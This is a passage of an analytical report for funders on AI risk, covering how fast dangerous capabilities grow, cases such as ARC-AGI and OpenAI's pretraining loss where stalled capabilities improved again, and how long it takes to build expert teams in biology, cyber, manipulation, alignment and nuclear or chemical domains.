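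Manipulation may be the domain least tied to general ability, since targeted training improved persuasion more than increasing model size did in AISI's experiments. If that holds for other kinds of manipulation, a funder can infer from a flat manipulation score that general progress alone is not producing the capability. But a general capability index might not help the funder anticipate renewed growth in manipulation, because a developer could cause it by training a model specifically to persuade.

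Funders therefore need different warning signs for different domains. For biology knowledge and cyber, which seem to draw heavily on general ability, faster progress on the index is a reason to test sooner, even where recent scores are flat. Such a speed-up may already be under way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Pretraining loss, a measure of how well models predict text, has also improved much faster in 2026. For manipulation, funders would do better to pay for regular direct tests, including tests of models trained to persuade.

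### Using a growth rate

A growth rate is most useful for timing work inside a domain. Suppose a cyber defence project takes a year. Over that year, the tasks that models can complete would become about 2.8 times as long at 8 months per doubling, 5.9 times at 4.7 months, and 17 times at 2.9 months. All three rates imply that the project should prepare for attacks well beyond today's, so a funder can act on that without knowing which rate is right. Other plans work at one rate and fail at another. If danger is four doublings away, a team that takes 24 months to build would be ready in time at 8 months per doubling, which gives it 32 months, but not at 4.7, which gives it about 19. In such cases the funder should look for a way to shorten the plan before arguing about the estimate.

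Growth rates also help a funder judge how long a safeguard will last. Companies can restrict access to their strongest closed models, but not to open models, which anyone can download. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open models matched the cyber performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. At that lag, restricting today's best model would keep its cyber capability out of general circulation for only about 4 to 7 months. The frontier would double about once or one and a half times in that period, at 4.7 months per doubling.

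Ranking harms needs other information. A simple estimate of the extra harm from AI in one year is

extra harm = number of attempts × added chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, as an invented example, that criminals make 10,000 serious cyberattacks a year and each success costs $1 million. If AI raises their chance of success by one percentage point, it adds $100 million a year in expected harm. Suppose also that there is one attempt a year to cause a pandemic, which would cost $1 trillion. If AI raises that attempt's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, it adds $1 billion. If AI's contribution to cyberattacks then doubles over the next year while its contribution to biology stays flat, the expected harm it adds through biology will still be five times as large.

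A doubling time for task length does not directly measure any of the three quantities. It gives some indication of how the added chance of success might change, but the relationship depends on defences, materials and the attacker's skill. Hong and colleagues came closer by comparing people who had AI with people who did not. A funder who wants to compare domains could pay for more such studies, all measuring how much more often people with AI succeed than similar people without it.

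## When stalled capabilities have started to improve again

The case for keeping people in a stalled domain depends on how often stalled capabilities start to improve again. Many sudden gains by AI systems are not clear examples of this, because they came in capabilities that were already improving or on tests too new to show whether progress had stalled.

### A test for a revival

An improvement counts here as a revival if it meets three conditions:

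- Results on the same measure stayed roughly flat for at least a year, over several model generations.
- They then rose by clearly more than the measure's normal variation, and in more than one model.
- Researchers can identify a cause, ideally by comparing models that have it with models that lack it.

The one-year minimum is a judgement, but without a stated period almost any sudden gain would qualify. Low scores on a new benchmark do not count as a stall, because models that fail a test in March and pass it in September may come from a line that had been improving steadily for years. Flat scores near the maximum don't count either, because the test can no longer measure progress. The third condition matters because funders need to know what caused one revival to judge whether the same thing could happen in another domain.

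### Pretraining

The most striking recent candidate concerns pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure called log-perplexity for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures a model's error in predicting text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Evaluators give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do this for every token in a text and average the results:

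log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the N correct tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69, and lower scores are better.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that models assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it.

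Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and that gains resumed with GPT-5.3. The exception to this flat period was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025 that scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. OpenAI could therefore already reduce its models' errors by building a bigger model, so the flat period partly reflects what it chose to build. Raschka goes further and argues that pretraining never reached a plateau, but that reinforcement learning got most of the attention.

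The cause is disputed. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user called gw argues that the simplest explanation is a backlog of research improvements and computing power. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding smaller improvements. Once it solved the scaling problem, it could apply all of those improvements together and use the computing power that had accumulated. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* similarly attributes the later model of that name to years of research across pretraining and reinforcement learning, though it is a product announcement.

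How developers divided their computing power may explain the lull before the break. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, post-training (everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning) used only a small part of training compute, and expanding it brought huge gains, so developers with limited compute used it there. This fits well with gw's account, since a company that returns to a neglected method can expect some quick gains.

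AI systems may also have begun to speed up the research. The difference matters to funders because a backlog runs out, while help from AI could grow as the models improve. Nine months of data is not enough to separate the two effects.

Part of the break could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The set is OpenAI's own code, so newer models might do better on it simply because developers now train them on more code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence against this. Ivanov calculated perplexity for open models separately on code, web text and other material, and all three scores rose and fell together.

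Anthropic's figures, published in December, make the break look partly specific to OpenAI. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly. One reason is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Techkoll also reports that METR puts OpenAI's speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how analysts fit the trend.

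Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index has a break at that date, although broad measures of capability should have accelerated too if models became so much better at predicting text. In a research note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that slower progress in another skill may have hidden the acceleration. A model's score depends both on how well it predicts text and on how well it uses a long series of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points on an index in one year, 2 from better prediction and 13 from better reasoning. If they gain another 15 the next year, 10 from prediction and 5 from reasoning, progress in prediction has sped up fivefold but the index rises at the same rate. This is a hypothesis, and METR reviews its research notes less thoroughly than its reports.

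Pretraining therefore meets the first two conditions, at least at OpenAI, but only partly meets the third. It is also an input to capability and poses no danger by itself. A funder who tracked only a single general index would have missed the change.

### A new training paradigm

In 2024, capability rose while pretraining loss barely moved. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two models from OpenAI's data that had roughly the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127, while the reasoning model o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, so it could not have reflected this improvement.

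One pair of models is weak evidence, but Ivanov found the same pattern across 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov used a linear fit to predict each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its log-perplexity and release date. At the same log-perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the best open models' improvement of 13.3 points a year. So methods other than better pretraining may account for about half the progress. Ivanov doubts that this figure applies directly to closed models.

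Progress across the industry sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in its index to April 2024, when the growth rate nearly doubled, and finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. April 2024 is some months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so the dates match only roughly. In its comparison of four measures, Epoch AI also noted that several things changed together, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer, and it could not fully separate their effects.

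This was a clear acceleration with a fairly well understood cause, but it was not a revival, because the general index had been rising before 2024. The distinction affects funding because teams will already be working on a capability that worries people when it accelerates, but there may be none working on a stalled capability when it revives.

The same change also reached different companies at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. If both companies were responding to reinforcement learning on reasoning, as nostalgebraist suspects, anyone who saw it work at OpenAI had about a year to prepare for it at Anthropic. That delay helps a funder concerned about how widely a capability spreads, but not one concerned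 about the first company to have it.

### The ARC-AGI tests

The clearest example of a stalled capability improving again is performance on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. François Chollet designed it to test whether a system can solve problems unlike any it has seen, and published the first version in 2019. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that general-purpose language models rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Models improved enormously at most other tasks over the same four years.

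Then scores jumped. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved about a fifth of the puzzles in September 2024, and a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% that December. OpenAI had trained that version on some of the public practice puzzles and gave it a lot of computing power. The version of o3 it released in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting, still about ten times GPT-4o's score.

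Steady progress cannot account for the jump from 5% to 75.7%, even though a steady rise in ability can make scores look flat at first and then steep, as in the invented 50-question test. On the same formula with s set to 1, the jump requires a gain of about 4.1 units of ability. GPT-3's true success rate is unknown, but even if it was as low as 0.1%, ability rose by only about 4 units between GPT-3 and GPT-4o. Models therefore gained as much ability in seven months as they had in the previous four years.

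GPT-4.5 had far more pretraining than GPT-4o but no training in step-by-step reasoning, and it scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1. This suggests that reasoning training, rather than more pretraining, caused the improvement. ARC-AGI-1 therefore meets all three conditions.

Scores on the later versions of ARC-AGI rose very fast, but neither rise followed a measured stall. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into small interactive games without telling it the rules or the goal, launched in March 2026. The best models scored under 1% at launch, and six months later ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%.

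Google DeepMind deferred research on goal drift partly because models scored poorly on ARC-AGI in early 2025. Those scores rose in less than two years, so the earlier low scores are no longer a reason to wait, although high scores on puzzles don't prove that a model's aims will drift.

### Scaffolding

Some of the progress on ARC-AGI-3 came from better software around the model. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with an adapted one. The new model therefore raised the standard score by 7.6 points, compared with the 37.2 points the older model gained from OpenAI's setup.

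Small changes can be enough to improve a stalled capability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company investigated the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, and the other allowed compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue. With both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

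An evaluator who used only the leaderboard would have concluded that that game was too hard for current AI. The model could already play it, but the test setup had kept the model from remembering what it had tried. This differs from a revival because the model needed no new ability. The effect for a funder is similar, though, since a capability that looked weak turns out to be strong within days.

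Among risk domains, cyber has the best measurements of scaffolding gains. AISI's two weeks of work on a scaffold in 2025 is one example. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues improved an agent's score on beginners' hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to its starting point, using eight hours on one specialised chip and no outside help. Some of their methods retrained the model, so scaffolding does not account for all of the gain. In 2026, AISI also got longer cyber horizons by using larger token budgets. More tokens are not the same as better scaffolding, but agents with tools and memory need them.

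None of these gains is a revival either, because cyber was already improving quickly. But they show that a modest effort can raise a score by as much as a new model might. So before a funder accepts that a capability has stalled, someone should spend a few weeks trying to raise the score with better scaffolding. Evaluators have done less of this in manipulation and biology than in cyber, so flat scores in those domains are less reassuring.

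### Persuasion

Two large studies by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues show how one way of improving a capability can yield diminishing returns while another still works. The first, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), compared 24 language models of very different sizes. The models wrote 720 messages on ten US political issues, which the researchers tested in a randomised survey experiment with nearly 26,000 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Once the researchers allowed for whether a message was coherent and on topic, the advantage of size shrank towards zero. The leading models already wrote coherent messages almost every time, so making them bigger could do little to improve coherence further.

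The second study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), tested training methods as well as model size, and found ways to make AI more persuasive. A funder who had read only the first study could easily have concluded that AI persuasion had stalled. In the second, almost 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 models, some of which the researchers had trained specifically to persuade. That training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changes to the prompt raised it by up to 27%. For example, if an ordinary conversation moved someone's opinion by 6 points on a 100-point scale, the largest training effect would increase that to about 9 points, and the largest prompt effect to about 7.6. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

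These studies do not document a revival. The flat result compares models by size, not over time, and the two experiments used different formats, so their results do not form one series. But they suggest how much a company could gain by training its models to persuade. The gain would be limited, at least with these methods, since it would be an increase of half, and cyber horizons grow by half in under three months at AISI's faster rate.

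### Images and video in the laboratory

In biology, people worry that models that can interpret photos or video could give novices the practical help that written instructions leave out. For example, a novice could show a model a dish of dying cells and ask what went wrong.

There is little evidence that stalled capabilities have started to improve again. Models can answer difficult questions that include images. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) includes 322 such questions about practical problems in virology. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. But answering a written question about an image is much easier than guiding a beginner through physical lab work, and the test did not involve any beginners.

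Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial cannot isolate the effect of images. YouTube's popularity with both groups suggests that seeing a technique helps, but not that an AI system could provide the same help.

A trial could settle this by giving one group of novices text-only models and another group models that can see the novices' work. If about 6% of novices finish with text alone, researchers would need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 12%. Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 in each. A funder who wants warning that AI capabilities in biology are improving again could pay for a cheaper trial of one step, such as growing cells, where more than half of the novices succeeded.

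### Stalls that lasted and trends that slowed

These cases are a biased sample. People remember ARC-AGI-1 because scores on it rose so suddenly, while few people write about capabilities that are still flat. A fair estimate of how often stalled capabilities recover would need a list drawn up before anyone knew which ones would.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) comes close to showing stalled capabilities improving again, although it tracked performance across model sizes, not across years. It used 11 tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 competition to find tasks on which language models got worse as they got larger. When the same tasks were tried on models trained with up to five times as much computing power, performance began to improve on six and kept getting worse on four. If the tasks were a random sample, six out of 11 would be consistent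 with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 79%. But contestants had searched for odd failures, and some of those may have been easy for larger models to overcome.

Several capabilities have remained stalled or slow to improve. Manipulation was flat in Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro, and self-driving has improved far more slowly than software. Epoch AI's four measures can't be used to estimate how often stalled capabilities start improving again, because all four were already rising. But they do show that a new paradigm can speed up progress on some tasks without speeding it up on a related one. Three of the measures sped up, while the fourth kept improving at its old pace. That was WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

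Trends also slow down. Progress on pretraining loss at OpenAI nearly stopped after GPT-4 and stayed slow for almost three years, while the company's products kept improving through reinforcement learning. Naam's figures, which cover only a few months, suggest that growth in the length of tasks that models complete inside OpenAI has slowed too. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 will also stop rising, but only because GPT-6.2 Astra has reached the maximum of 100%.

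Pretraining's slowdown and recovery also suggest that stalls depend partly on where developers put their effort. Developers turned to reinforcement learning because it produced larger gains, and pretraining improved again when OpenAI got its larger training runs to work. If manipulation capabilities have stalled because no major company is trying to improve them, they could start improving again if one decides to.

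### How often, and with how much warning

The record contains one clear case of a stalled capability improving again, ARC-AGI-1, and one partial case, OpenAI's pretraining. Neither is a dangerous capability. These cases show that stalled capabilities can recover, but they don't support any particular estimate of how often. A funder who assumes a 20% chance of recovery is guessing, and should check whether the decision would be the same at 5% and at 40%.

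The table gives warning time as the time between an early public sign and a high score or faster trend, because none of these cases ended in a known danger.

| Case | Flat beforehand? | Change | Warning for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Yes, 2020 to mid-2024 | 5% to 76% | About 3 months, from o1-preview to o3 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Nearly, 2023 to late 2025 | About 7 times faster | None from the loss data, which came 9 months late |
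| ARC-AGI-2 competition | Too new to say | 24% to 91% | Up to 12 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Too new to say | Under 1% to 63% | Up to 6 months |
| Persuasion | Only as models grew larger | Up to 51% from special training | Unknown, as there is no series over time |

None of the measured warnings was longer than a year, so a team that takes 18 or 24 months to build would have been late in every case if a high score had meant immediate danger. High scores usually don't mean that. In Hong and colleagues' trial, for example, practical help lagged far behind test results. The warning before a harmful revival could therefore be considerably longer than the measured ones.

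The pretraining case also shows that developers' likely choices can be a better warning than scores. In September 2025, about five months before the break, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would probably train GPT-6 with more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch did not forecast how fast the loss would fall, but it correctly expected developers to return to larger training runs. Anyone concerned about manipulation could look for similar signs, such as companies hiring people to work on persuasion or rewarding models for changing users' opinions.

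Funders could also collect the missing data at low cost. An evaluator could publish a list of 20 capabilities that look stalled today and retest all of them every six months, using the best available scaffolding. If four revived within two years, the estimated revival rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 42%. That interval is still wide, but the sample would include capabilities that stayed stalled.

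## How long it takes to build expertise in each risk domain

In the cases measured so far, outsiders had at most a year's warning before a capability jumped. Whether a year is enough depends on how long it takes to build a working team in the relevant domain. The lead times of 18 and 24 months in the earlier examples were assumptions, and real lead times vary a good deal between domains.

### The parts of lead time

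A new team first has to find and train people. In some domains the staff then need security clearances, or a laboratory needs approval to handle dangerous material. The team also has to build tests, measure how well people do on them without AI, and earn enough trust that agencies share threat information and companies share models. Finally, somebody has to put defences in place, such as software patches or vaccines.

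Getting funding can take less time than building expertise. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its much larger grant to Resolution took six weeks, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

More money speeds up work that people can do in parallel. Four specialists can write four test tasks at once, if the funder can find them. Money does little to speed up steps that have to wait for earlier ones, a property of research that Ord calls serial depth. Staff can't write classified tests until they have clearance, and a study of whether a change of opinion lasts six months takes at least six months.

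Suppose a funder wants a team that can test AI models for knowledge of chemical weapons. In this example the grant takes as long as Resolution's did. Clearance takes 243 days, or eight months, which ClearanceJobs, a US recruitment site, reported in 2026 as the average for a contractor's first Top Secret clearance. The other durations are invented. All figures are in months:

| Step | Basic plan | Twice the budget | Recruits already cleared |
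|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Recruitment | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Clearance | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Building tests | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 17.5 | 13.5 | 9.5 |

Doubling the budget would save only half as much time as hiring people who already have clearance, even on the optimistic assumption that it halves the time needed for recruitment and test-building. Having staff write unclassified tests while they wait for clearance could also save up to four months at no extra cost.

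A capability that is three doublings from being dangerous, and that doubles every 4.7 months, would become dangerous in about 14 months. The basic plan would take longer than that, the plan with the larger budget would finish barely in time, and the cleared recruits would be ready with more than four months to spare.

### Biology

The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab is an example of building capacity in biology almost from nothing. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (24 October 2026) promises £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will be an independent non-profit and will start by working on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

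The announcement gives no opening date. The government also named no director or site, and did not say over how many years it would spend the £100 million (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*).

The closest thing to a timetable is a job advertisement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Deputy Director, AI Biosecurity Lab*, which was online by June 2026. The successful candidate would have twelve months to recruit a chair and three founding executives, arrange access to classified computing and data, and secure the lab's funding. Ministers had already agreed to the project, and a small team with relevant expertise was at work. If the twelve months began in summer 2026, the lab would have its leaders and secure systems by about summer 2027, with most of its research still to be done.

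Up to two-thirds of the headline £300 million is in-kind support rather than cash. OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. This support can speed up analysis, but it can't pay a virologist's salary or equip a laboratory. The lab's public partners may help more with the slow steps, because they include the UK Health Security Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which already have specialists and facilities.

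Laboratory trials add more time. Hong and colleagues ran an eight-week trial whose results took roughly half a year to appear, and the organisers first had to design it and recruit novices. A funder who ordered such a trial at the first sign of a revival could easily wait a year for the results.

Physical defences take longer still. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That exceptional speed depended on huge public spending and years of earlier research on related viruses. Most of the world's population then waited many more months for a dose.

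### Cyberattack

A large profession already does most cyber defence work, an advantage that biology lacks. A June 2026 US executive order led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates the repair of software weaknesses across critical infrastructure. It launched in July, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026). The launch took at most two months, compared with a planned year for the UK lab, though this is weak evidence of how well the clearinghouse works. Research institutes can take longer to start work on cyber. France launched its AI evaluation institute, INESIA, in January 2025, and the roadmap that made AI and cyber an explicit priority came out 13 months later.

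Few people understand both machine learning and practical security. The Paris Peace Forum, which consulted researchers and funders in ten countries, calls this mixed expertise the hardest thing to build and keep, because AI laboratories offer better pay and computing resources, while funders and journals reward people for staying in one discipline. Many of those consulted would benefit from more funding, but the shortage they report is consistent with the general shortage of experienced AI safety staff.

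Cyber tests also wear out quickly. AISI's main suite went from usable to nearly exhausted between February and May 2026. A simple formula gives the useful life of a suite:

useful life = doubling time × log₂(longest task / current time horizon)

A task suite whose longest task is eight times as long as the best model's horizon lasts about 14 months if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, or about nine months if it doubles every 2.9 months, the rate implied by larger token budgets. To last two years at the slower rate, a suite needs tasks 34 times as long as the current horizon. For a model with a two-hour horizon, those tasks would be 68 hours long, which makes them expensive to time.

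A cyber team that stopped work for a year would therefore return to nearly useless tests. It could probably rebuild them in months, so the break would do less harm than a similar one in biology.

### Manipulation

Experiments on manipulation need large numbers of people because opinions vary so much. The persuasion experiment with nearly 77,000 participants, which Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, describes as AISI's first paper in *Science*, had to compare many models and methods. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is roughly

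n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of opinions and δ is the difference the researchers want to detect. If σ is 25 on a 100-point scale, detecting a three-point difference between two models takes about 1,100 people per group, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 9,800.

Recruiting participants is mostly a matter of money, since survey companies can recruit thousands of people quickly. An experienced team could probably run a study of single conversations within a few months.

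Studies of AI's lasting influence on people are slow. A study of whether an AI companion shifts someone's beliefs over a year takes at least a year, plus time to recruit participants and analyse the results. Adding participants makes the results more precise but doesn't produce them sooner. Developers would release several new models in the meantime.

A small team could survey the same few thousand volunteers every few months and record which AI products they use. If a much more persuasive model came out, the team would already have measurements from before people used it. Researchers who started after the release could not collect those measurements, however much money they had.

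### Loss of control and alignment

New alignment researchers can start quickly. MATS, a fellowship that pairs them with experienced mentors, lasts 10 to 12 weeks. It took 446 fellows in four years, and about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. That suggests roughly 90 of them join the field each year, though some would have done so anyway. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year and added a biosecurity track, so it can now train people for more than one domain.

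People who can lead research are much harder to find. Resolution, the organisation that received Coefficient Giving's $160 million, was set up in June 2026 and announced the grant in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). It hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. In its launch post, Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one of the bottlenecks on spending in the field. It acknowledges that its own hiring may make the shortage worse.

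The terms of the grant reflect this uncertainty. Resolution gets $108 million as a base, and the other $52 million, almost a third of the total, depends on whether it can hire enough people and how much computing it needs.

Resolution's founders include AISI's chief scientist, two members of AISI's Alignment Team and staff from Timaeus, a smaller research organisation. The field has gained a large organisation faster than it has gained researchers, and AISI has to replace the staff who left. Resolution does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, so it will do little to train the next group of research leaders.

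Other organisations have similar plans. FAR.AI, a non-profit safety laboratory, intends to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 in a year (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). AISI also runs a grant fund for alignment, which grew from just over £15 million in July 2025 (AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025) to £27 million by the time AISI published *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If all these organisations expand at once, they will compete for the same few experienced people, and some of the extra money will go into higher salaries.

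### Nuclear and chemical weapons

An outside researcher can check whether a model will discuss a nuclear or chemical weapon, but often can't tell whether the answer is correct, because the relevant details are classified. Only specialists with security clearance can write or mark the hardest tests. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist/Engineer, Biological and Chemical Models* job is likewise open only to people who can pass Developed Vetting, the UK's check for its most sensitive posts, which mostly limits it to UK nationals.

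A US Top Secret clearance takes an average of 243 days, according to ClearanceJobs, with 20 days to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. A Secret clearance takes an average of 197 days. These averages cover defence contractors. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for US nuclear weapons, vets people separately, but Top Secret clearances take longer than Secret ones there too, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics*. Such US figures need some caution because the GAO, the government's auditor, found that agencies had reported inaccurate and incomplete data for 2024.

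Governments can speed up security clearances. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics FY2026-Q3* (2026) shows that US investigation times for high-risk posts, including those that need Top Secret clearance, fell from 157 days to 60. The 60-day figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, which helps explain why it is lower than the 97 days ClearanceJobs gives. But a foundation can't pay to have its staff cleared faster.

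An organisation can hire people who already have clearance. The Performance Accountability Council reports that moving a vetted worker to a new organisation within the US defence department takes up to two days. It also reports that about 80% of people going through federal vetting can start work before the final decision. That figure covers all kinds of posts, including many with no access to weapons secrets, and only about half of agencies supplied data.

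### Estimates by domain

The last column below gives the time from a funder's decision to having a team that can run trusted tests. Each figure is a judgement based on the steps above, and excludes the extra time needed to develop vaccines, patches and other defences.

| Domain | Slowest step | Durations on record | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Laboratory trials and specialist hiring | Measured: 8 weeks of laboratory work (Hong and colleagues). Planned: 12 months to set up the UK lab (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology) | 12–24 months |
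| Cyberattack | Hiring people who know both AI and security | Measured: at most 2 months to launch a US clearinghouse (Paris Peace Forum) | 3–9 months |
| Manipulation | Following people over time | None | 4–8 months for single conversations, 18–24 for lasting effects |
| Loss of control and alignment | Developing research leaders | Measured: 10–12 weeks of first training (MATS). Planned: 2 years to reach 40–80 staff (Resolution) | 6–12 months with experienced recruits, several years without |
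| Nuclear and chemical | Security clearance | Measured: 243 days for US Top Secret (ClearanceJobs) | 12–18 months, or about 9 with cleared recruits |

With a year's warning, a funder could safely wait to build expertise in cyber, and probably in simple persuasion tests. In biology, a new team would be ready in time only if everything went well.

### What a funder loses when a team disbands

The main argument for standing capacity is that a disbanded team leaves little behind for its successor. Some of what its members know is hard to write down. Resolution, for example, says researchers learn which theorems to prove and which experiments to run through long experience and intensive mentoring.

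The US nuclear weapons programme suffered such a loss after it stopped making a classified material, code-named Fogbank, around 1989. When engineers needed the material again in the 2000s to refurbish warheads, they had few records, and most of the people who had made it were gone. They spent years relearning the process. Making an unusual material is probably harder to relearn than testing an AI model, so this is an extreme case.

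A series of measurements is also hard to replace. By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 leading models over two years, which is why it could publish trends. A new team could repeat some of that work if the old models were still available, but it could not go back and survey people before they used a new AI product.

Contacts with AI developers also take time to rebuild. The Paris Peace Forum notes that most independent researchers get access to the best models through arrangements that developers can withdraw. Resolution expects that developers may require good security before they share their strongest models. Beaumont says companies keep working with AISI because its evaluations are rigorous and reproducible, qualities a team can show only by doing evaluations.

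The Paris Peace Forum describes two funding losses closer to AI safety. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and so did its research fund, which had committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months. Grantees suddenly lost their support, and no other funder was ready to take them all on. The second loss was planned. The Hewlett Foundation ended its cyber programme in 2023, after giving $160 million over about a decade and about a year before the period covered by AISI's faster estimate of cyber growth. In July 2026 Hewlett announced a new five-year, $100 million initiative, with protecting critical infrastructure against AI-enabled threats as a core priority.

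Hewlett's return supports the case for hedging, because the foundation left cybersecurity and came back after AI had made it urgent. But its programme had mostly funded civic and policy work, so keeping it open might not have produced tests of AI models. Both cases are good evidence that funding can disappear quickly, but weaker evidence that expertise was lost as a result, because neither includes a count of the specialists who left their field.

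UK security vetting gives a rough idea of how long it takes to restore a neglected function. The service, which the government formed in 2017, had a history of under-resourcing. In April 2022 it completed only 7% of Developed Vetting cases within its 95-day target, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). Civil Service World's *Vetting better* describes 12 months of work to clear the backlogs. By November 2025 the service was consistently meeting its targets, according to a minister's answer to Parliament (Jarvis, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, 2025). So recovery took about a year in an organisation that still had its staff and systems, and a team that had closed completely would probably need longer.

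### How quickly researchers can switch

The pandemic is the best counterexample. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2021) found in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science* that science shifted rapidly to COVID-19 once the virus appeared, and that scientists in every field made large jumps from their earlier work. If AI manipulation suddenly became dangerous, many psychologists, statisticians and software engineers might also switch fields quickly, and much of what they know would transfer. A statistician who has designed a drug trial can design a persuasion trial, and an engineer who has built a test environment for cyber capabilities can build one for self-replication.

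The "pivot penalty" in the title refers to the tendency of scientists' new work to have less impact the further it is from what they did before. There is evidence of a penalty even for people who have little to give up. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who changed discipline when they applied for a PhD were less likely to be admitted and, once enrolled, less likely to graduate. They were also no more likely than others to do exceptional work.

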